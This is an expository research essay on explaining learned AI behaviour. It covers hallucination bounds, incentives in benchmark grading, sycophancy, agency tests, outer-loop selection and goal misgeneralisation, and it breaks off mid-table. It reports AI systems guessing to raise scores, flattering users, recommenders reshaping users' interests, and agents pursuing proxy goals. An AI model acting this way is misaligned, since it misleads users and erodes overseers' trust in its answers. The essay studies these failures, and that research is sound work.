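Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains statistically why such errors arise in pretraining, the long phase of learning to predict text, and uses grading to explain why they persist through later training.

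The statistical argument applies even if every sentence in the training text is true. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that sorts one from the other, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

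$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and the share of the training text they really make up. Ordinary training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its average prediction penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

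Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells a word. A model can only memorise birthdays, because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it will have missed using a method from Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of a sample consists of facts that occur exactly once, then about 20 per cent of further examples will concern facts that aren't in the sample. When asked about one of these facts, a model that imitates the text gives a date as often as the text would, but it has to guess which date.

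Their bound for such arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples that are facts stated once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With $s$ at 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate rises from about 8 per cent with a million examples to about 18 per cent with a hundred million.

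A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong. Pretraining doesn't produce such a model because it would predict text very poorly, and in this sense the pressure to imitate text leads to false statements.

People knew that models hallucinate long before this analysis, but it does predict which facts a model will get wrong and roughly how often. That makes it easier to refute than the argument about ciphers. It covers other errors, such as miscounting letters, less precisely. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. The number of Ds isn't an obscure fact, and Kalai and colleagues class the mistake as the error of a poor model. They note that networks receive words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter.

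A rival explanation of hallucination comes from the theory of computation. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, number all possible models and all possible questions. They define the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. (Their proof that every model is wrong infinitely often doesn't work as printed. They pick the model for question $k$ by the remainder of $k$ divided by $k+1$, which is always $k$, so the proof again establishes only one error per model.) The argument doesn't predict how often a model errs or on which questions, so it can't explain why models get obscure people's birthdays wrong and Einstein's right. Kalai and colleagues also deny that hallucination is inevitable in any practical sense, since a program with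 a database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and output "I don't know" for everything else.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which beats the 0 points for "I don't know" whenever $p > 0$. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

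Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right now earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so answering beats abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The September 2025 version of the paper gives 2, which doesn't follow from its own formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.) These are the average scores for answering:

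| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic describes the best policy for someone who wants points. A benchmark score doesn't affect a finished model, because its weights no longer change. The grading can still influence models in two ways. Developers may use the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, so each lucky guess strengthens the model's tendency to guess. Or they may train several versions of a model and release the one with the best scores.

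Suppose two versions of a model can each reliably answer 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The guesser scores 70 per cent to the abstainer's 60, so the developer releases it, although no benchmark result changed its weights. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the guesser would average −0.2 points per question and the abstainer 0.6. Choosing between finished versions is closer to natural selection than gradient training is, because it selects among whole individuals. If developers build the next model with the winner's recipe, that model inherits the tendency to guess. To explain such a model by its selection pressures, we would have to know about the versions its developers discarded.

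The main text of the paper reports no training experiment to show that grading has this effect. It reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. The chart fits the argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of grading from the effects of everything else that changed.

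*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct intervention, using reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse when they were unsure. The researchers found that a model with 4 billion weights could match the calibration of leading models, and they take this as support for several of Kalai's hypotheses. The result shows that rewarding well-judged refusals can produce them. But the original guessing could still have another source, such as human raters who like confident answers, or a scarcity of "I don't know" in the training text.

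Models may also guess because they can't tell what they know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both ability and incentive as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Its design compares requests about real but obscure works with requests that have no correct answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs, so a difference in behaviour would be hard to explain by ability.

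Kalai and colleagues propose a measurement that could show whether a model that guesses has a high score as its as-if objective or merely a habit of answering, although they present it as a test of honesty about confidence. It involves varying the confidence threshold stated in the prompt and checking whether the model changes how often it answers. A model with a high score as its as-if objective should abstain much more often when the penalty for a mistake is 9 points than when it is 1, whereas a model with only a habit of answering would answer regardless.

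### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train a model on human preferences by showing people two answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they choose. If people choose agreeable answers even slightly more often than the answers' quality warrants, agreeing tends to earn more reward, and training strengthens the tendency to agree. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues to support the claim that raters do prefer answers that agree with them. In their 2023 study of preference data, whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

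In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the update had unintentionally made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also released the update partly because users in small trials seemed to like the new version, so user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release.

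We would expect a change in this direction from the preference data, but OpenAI explained it only afterwards and had changed several things at once. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports a more deliberate test, which split the reward into parts so that a model could earn credit for resisting a user's pressure and separate credit for responding to evidence. After reinforcement learning with this reward, models gave way to pressure less and responded to evidence more. An initial round of training, in which the models imitated good answers, had made them less responsive to context.

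Preference training may not be where the tendency begins. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) attributes it to a mechanism that models already have after pretraining and that later stages only tune. This is plausible, because in ordinary text a remark such as "I think the answer is 12" is often followed by 12. The authors added remarks of this kind to questions that the model Tulu could answer correctly, and measured how often it gave way:

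| Stage of training | Arithmetic, answering at once | Arithmetic, reasoning first | Knowledge, answering at once | Knowledge, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on preferences | 79% | 19% | 88% | 63% |
| After further training on checkable answers | 90% | 1% | 96% | 65% |

When Tulu answered immediately, it gave in more often after the second stage, which rewarded correct answers rather than agreement. An explanation based only on human approval wouldn't predict that. The evidence is weak, because the experiment was small and the two stages may not have used the same questions, but it suggests that people's preferences are at most part of the cause.

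The effect of reasoning helps test whether "win the user's approval" is a good as-if objective for Tulu. A policy that behaved as if it wanted approval would have a reason to agree with the user whether or not it had worked out the answer. But after the preference stage, working out the sum first cut the rate of agreement from 79 per cent to 19. The fall to 1 per cent after the second stage is less informative, since that stage rewarded correct answers. The user's opinion seems to act more like the commonness of a sentence in the cipher test, which pulls the model towards one answer but matters less once the model has derived its own. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is harder to explain this way, because flattery goes beyond repeating an answer the user has suggested.

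## Testing an explanation by retraining, and whose objective it reveals

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. A cleaner method is to change one feature of the training, train again and compare the results. If the coin agent runs right because running right led to the coin, then agents trained in levels where running right doesn't lead to the coin should behave differently. A by-product of the kind Gould and Lewontin had in mind should persist when its supposed benefit is removed.

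### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base a definition of agency on this sort of test. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

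Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

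$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30$$

Training should therefore produce a mouse that goes right. Suppose the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, which swaps the two figures. A mouse that trains again learns to go left and gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, while a mouse that doesn't retrain keeps going right and gets it 30 per cent of the time.

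Kenton and colleagues call a change made before the policy is fixed a pre-policy intervention, and one made afterwards a post-policy intervention. The policy can adapt only to a pre-policy intervention. The retrained mouse and the frozen mouse face the same changed environment and differ only in whether the change came before or after their policies were fixed.

Not every change to the world is a useful test. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the advantage of going right, $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which changes sign only when exactly one of the two probabilities crosses one half.

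| Change to the world | Best choice | Retrained mouse gets | Frozen mouse gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | Left | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mouse usually slips ($p = 0.25$) | Left | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both of these | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cheese less predictable ($q = 0.6$) | Right | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Someone who tried only the last change would see no difference between the mice and might wrongly conclude that the cheese had nothing to do with the mouse's behaviour. A researcher has to work out what the explanation predicts for each change before retraining.

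### Graphs with mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a general procedure for finding which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. An ordinary causal graph for the mouse has an arrow from its choice $D$ to its position $X$, and one from $X$ to its reward $U$. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the rule that governs each variable. The node $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be.

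An experimenter draws the arrows between these extra nodes by varying one node, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether another changes. Moving the cheese changes the decision rule, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips also changes the rule, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones, because the mouse's choice affects its position, but its rule for choosing depends on how choices lead to positions.

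So far, the graph doesn't distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. To tell them apart, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The reward has no effects in the graph to cut, so the arrow from $\tilde U$ disappears only if the mouse's choice stops affecting where it goes. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal. They call the variable whose mechanism the arrow starts from a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it points to a decision.

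They prove that the procedure recovers the true structure under five assumptions. The assumption hardest to meet in real training is that the decision-maker adopts the best policy after every intervention. Learners often don't, especially if a researcher retrains by continuing from the finished network. Under the plain softmax gradient, after the cheese moves, a new mouse that initially chooses at random needs about 17 of the equation's units of time to reach a 90 per cent chance of going left. A trained mouse that initially goes left one time in a thousand needs about 1,280. If the experiment stopped at 100 units, the trained mouse would seem indifferent to the cheese. Retraining should therefore normally start from new random weights.

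### Selection by an outer loop

The same reward can also favour different behaviour under different training methods. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with learners that could influence their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by making them more predictable, and its developers want it to do only the former.

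Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* from the learner otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. These distinctions matter because someone who reads the reward function learns only which incentives are present.

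Their test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the reward at the next step by a whole point. The researchers used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each update counted only the immediate reward. A learner trained this way should defect, although it would earn more in the long run by cooperating. Learners with no other training almost always defected.

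The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and discount factor stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common when the intervals were shorter and selection therefore happened more often.

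One reason the outer loop can produce cooperation is that it can take account of a longer period than the updates inside it. But cooperation appeared even when the program copied learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is now receiving the benefit. Copying the current high scorers therefore tends to copy cooperators. To separate the two effects, they tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

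Context swapping, the attempted remedy, is also a good retraining test. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one cooperates, another receives the benefit. If cooperation spread because cooperators collected their own delayed rewards, it should disappear under swapping. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without the outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when there were only ten of them and copying happened at every step. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, because the swap changed only who received the delayed part of each move's payoff.

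The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both its users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the copies of the environment diverged and needed different recommendations.

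The simulation can't show how large the effect is on real news sites, because the researchers built the influence on users into it. But together with the prisoner's dilemma, it shows that "the reward was for accuracy" doesn't fully describe the selection pressure. A company that trains several versions of a model and repeatedly builds on the best scorer is running a crude outer loop, and may select for delayed effects that the reward inside each training run ignores.

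### What retraining can miss

The learners in the prisoner's dilemma each had a single adjustable number, so repeating the experiment took almost no computation. Few developers would retrain a large language model several times to test one explanation. They can retrain a small model instead, but a pressure that shapes a large model may have no visible effect on a small one, as with the rare tasks that only larger models learned. They can also repeat just the final stage of training, which leaves in place whatever the model learned earlier.

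Retraining a single model isn't enough, because chance can decide the outcome. Krueger and colleagues trained learners without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. In 10 of 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds, the learner cooperated most of the time, and in the others it learned to defect. This happened only when they gave the learner a particular starting state and one artificial memory. If a third of runs behave in some way, a researcher who trains three learners has a 30 per cent chance of seeing none that do. They would need to train eight to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

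Some pressures are also hard to vary separately. Moving the coin to the middle of each level makes the rounds shorter, so the agent gets less practice with the obstacles past the coin. If it then plays worse at the far end, either the coin's position or the lost practice could be the cause. The problem is worse with human feedback, because raters favour both correct answers and agreeable ones, and these are the same when the user is right. Removing every example in which the model agreed with the user would also remove much of the reward for being correct.

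A behaviour may also persist after retraining because several pressures support it. If raters like confident answers and the benchmarks penalise abstaining, correcting only the benchmarks may leave a model guessing as before. That wouldn't show that the benchmarks had no influence on the original model. The clearest result is a change in the predicted direction, repeated across many seeds, after an intervention that left the other pressures nearly unchanged.

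### The training process or the policy?

Suppose a researcher retrains the coin agent with the coin in a new place, and the new agents learn to go there. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, getting the coin is the utility. Yet the original agent mostly ran past the coin when its designers moved it after training had ended. These results are compatible because they are about different systems. Retraining shows what the training process adapts policies to achieve, while the original agent's behavior shows what one finished policy responds to.

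Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process and its policy together as the agent, and say that the frozen policy alone in general isn't one. They compare the frozen policy to a thermostat. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

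The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a graph containing a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the accuracy of its readings. In this graph, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. If the researcher leaves out accuracy, the thermometer becomes the utility. Similarly, a researcher who recorded whether the coin agent reached the end of the level, but not whether it got the coin, could conclude that training was aimed at reaching the end.

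A frozen network can still pass the test if it adapts within an episode. For example, a mouse might play many rounds in a row with a fixed rule of repeating its last choice if it brought cheese and switching if it didn't. If the cheese is on the right in 70 per cent of rounds, this mouse goes right 70 per cent of the time, and if the cheese is on the left in 70 per cent of rounds, it goes right 30 per cent of the time. Either way, it gets cheese in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ per cent of rounds. A mouse that always goes right averages only 50 per cent if each new episode is equally likely to favour either side, so training on such episodes favours the rule that adapts.

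The adaptive mouse's weights don't change, but it responds to a lasting change in the effects of its actions, so it should count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. They count humans as agents partly because one can tell people about such a change. By that reasoning, a frozen language model that reads "the cheese is now on the left" and goes left would also qualify. The definition is easy to meet, since the mouse needs to remember only its last choice and whether it found cheese.

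### Reasons that no one represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute reasons to a frozen policy without attributing thoughts to it. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) argued that psychology must explain intelligence without presupposing it, and took Darwin's theory as his model for doing so. In his later work, as Rouse explains in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms have reasons for what they do, which he calls free-floating rationales, even if they can't represent those reasons. For example, a warbler has a good reason to leave New Hampshire before winter even if it has no concept of winter.

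On this view, the frozen mouse's reason for going right is that the cheese was usually there during training. That remains its reason after the cheese moves, though it is no longer a good one. Similarly, the adaptive mouse's reason for following its rule is that repeating successful choices was rewarded across episodes. Neither mouse needs to represent anything. Citing these reasons seems to add no predictive power for anyone who already knows what training rewarded, but it is a convenient way to summarize the part of the selection history that mattered.

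Dennett also thinks there is no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. His test is whether attributing them to a system helps predict what it does. By that standard, "it wants cheese" describes the frozen mouse poorly, because it gives wrong predictions as soon as the cheese moves, while "it wants to go right" still gives correct ones. For the adaptive mouse, "it wants cheese" is the better description.

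### Learning and the role of internal states

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Fred Dretske's conditions for an action, which require more than useful prediction. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them tasty. Its visual state for red pellets then comes to cause pecking, because that state has correlated with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the state now represents the pellets and causes the pecking because of what it represents.

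The frozen mouse that always goes right doesn't meet Dretske's conditions, because none of its internal states carries information about the cheese. If it had learned to follow its nose, it would meet them, since its response to the smell would have come to control its movements because the smell was linked to the cheese. Freezing it afterwards wouldn't matter, because the conditions concern how the connection arose. The adaptive mouse meets them if, during training, its memory of the last round came to control its next choice because that memory carried information about where the cheese was.

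Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. A partial answer is that thermostats would otherwise qualify, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, meets them because it learns to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pandas. Butlin would also require the learning to be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and so help to earn reward over a whole episode.

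Butlin classifies some systems differently from Kenton and colleagues. On Butlin's account, a policy that learned by reinforcement over many steps, such as the coin agent, remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its learning history still explains its actions. A network trained to copy that policy's moves isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its own learning didn't depend on what the moves led to. Butlin also excludes most systems that learn only which of several fixed options brings the most reward, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The mouse on the ice makes one choice per round, so it isn't an agent on Butlin's account even while it is learning, though it is the standard example of one in *Discovering Agents*.

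### Function, goal and unity of purpose

The dispute is partly about the word "goal", which biologists use in several ways. They may say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because the bees want the queen's offspring reared instead. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes this as an ultimate explanation in psychological language. The bees have no such desire, and "goal" here means the behaviour's evolutionary function. Animal psychologists use the term in a proximate sense, for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the outcome.

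A behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, and the philosopher Larry Wright described the goal of this movement as a steady light level. Okasha thinks its function is more likely something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. Similarly, the function of a frozen coin agent's running right was to reach the coin, but the goal of that behaviour, if it has one, might be the wall.

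Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can settle what a system's goal is, because too many goals fit the same behaviour. He thinks the most promising basis for treating goals as objective is an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. A frozen network could have such a representation, whether or not it can adapt to new consequences. Okasha also criticises the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criterion for goal-directed action in animals, which resembles Kenton and colleagues' test. Under Dickinson's criterion, an action is goal-directed only if the animal can learn that a different action now brings the reward. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn this.

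Adapting within an episode doesn't prove that an agent has an inner goal either. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan their long detours to reach prey, steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their view. The adaptive mouse's rule is even simpler. Deciding whether a network represents its goal therefore requires tests on its internals, which retraining can't replace.

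Okasha does see value in treating an evolved organism as if it had a goal, provided that its traits serve a single end. An ant infected with a liver fluke loses this unity of purpose. It forages for itself by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep is likely to eat it and so let the fluke complete its life cycle. Anyone who treats the ant as pursuing one goal will misunderstand its behavior.

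The coin agent had only one source of reward, so it is fairly safe to assume that its training had a single objective. That assumption is riskier for a language model that learned to predict text, then to please raters, and then to give answers that a program could check. Retraining might show that each stage shaped a different part of the model's behaviour. The training would then have several objectives, and the finished model might have no single one.

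## Why one training environment fits several objectives

Even when training has only one source of reward, it can fit several objectives. If two objectives recommend equally rewarded behaviour in every situation that training contains, the rewards can't favour one over the other. The coin agent is a simple example. Suppose one skilled policy always makes for the coin, and another always makes for the right-hand end of the level and takes no notice of coins. They would score as follows:

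| Level | Part of training? | "Reach the coin" | "Go to the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, easy ground | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the right-hand end, past lava and monsters | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | No | 10 | 0 |
| Coin on the ground halfway along | No | 10 | 10 |

A developer could generate a million more levels like the first two without finding out which policy training had produced. The third level distinguishes the possible policies, but the fourth doesn't, because a policy that ignores the coin runs into it anyway.

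Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the problem formally. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ a proxy for it, and $V^R(\pi;\ell)$ the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\ell$ under goal $R$. The level cannot separate the goals if

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

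On such a level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes a policy for pursuing the proxy well.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents ran past it but still dodged the obstacles on their way to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, a term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent remains competent out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training, but pursues an unintended objective that earned reward in training. An agent that fell into the lava would have shown a loss of skill instead. Langosco and colleagues present their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

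They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further. To interpret the failures, the researchers calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than such a policy would, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

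Later work found much the same. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. The agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, less than 4 percentage points more than a policy that always moves right, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain the difference. An observer who saw only the success rate could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin somewhat clumsily. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same pair of environments to study agents that can ask for help, and shows an agent jumping over the coin and continuing to the right.

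"Go to the right-hand end" could mean heading for the wall there or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times that it got there, which supports "move right". But the network's critic gave its highest estimates of future reward when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had trained on the same levels and rewards but generalized to new levels in different ways.

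The same researchers found other ambiguities in two maze games. One agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, which used up one key each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

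Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation without reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" In the examples, "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" led to the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or want anything, so the misgeneralised goal is an as-if objective.

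### Beetles and beer bottles

The evolutionary traps mentioned earlier are failures of the same kind. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the females, which are large, flightless and, like the bottles, brown and shiny. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the researchers' account, in which two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour and six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the researchers moved it, and one stayed while ants bit it.

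Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the male beetles responded to the colour of the glass and the light reflected from its bumps. Observations of six beetles can't show which mattered more. Before people left bottles by the road, a large, brown, shiny object on the ground was almost always a female, so "mate with a female" and "mate with anything large, brown and shiny" led to about the same number of offspring. Selection therefore favoured males that responded to these cues, and they responded the same way to bottles.

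Selection continues to act on the beetles but not on the coin agent. If some males inherit a tendency to pass over bottles, they should leave more young, and the attraction to bottles may eventually disappear. The coin agent's policy is frozen, so it will run past the coin for as long as anyone uses it.

### What behaviour reveals about reward

An observer who sees only behaviour faces an even more basic ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working back from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state $s$. The policy's action $\pi(s)$ must then lead to a future at least as good as any other action $a$ would, which, as Oh shows in *Inverse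 Reinforcement Learning*, means that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from $s'$ onward under the policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, then $V$ is zero everywhere and the condition holds for every policy, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

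Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states that end the game, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every path from the same starting state $s_0$ gains or loses the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best. In the coin game, let $\Phi$ be the agent's distance from the left-hand edge and ignore discounting. The new reward adds a point for every step right, subtracts a point for every step left, and subtracts the agent's final distance from that edge when the game ends. The new and original rewards have the same optimal behaviour in every possible level, even though the new one appears to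 reward moving right.

Langosco and colleagues separate this harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters, using a distinction from Amin and Singh. Ambiguity is representational if the two rewards are different ways of writing the same preferences. It is experimental if the rewards would recommend different behaviour in some situation the observer hasn't seen. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are experimentally ambiguous, and moving the coin away from that end shows which one the agent is pursuing.

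Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity various kinds of data leave, even in unlimited amounts:

| What the observer knows | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An optimal policy's behaviour in the states it visits | The same, plus nearly everything about the states it doesn't visit |
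| The exact total reward of every possible path from the start | Changes of the $\Phi$ type, with $\Phi$ zero at the start, plus rewards for anything the agent can't reach |

They also prove that small changes in how the world works can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. The icy floor of the previous section provides an example. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and this time the cheese is always on the right. Compare two rewards:

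| | Chooses right, lands right | Chooses right, slips left | Chooses left, slips right | Chooses left, lands left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
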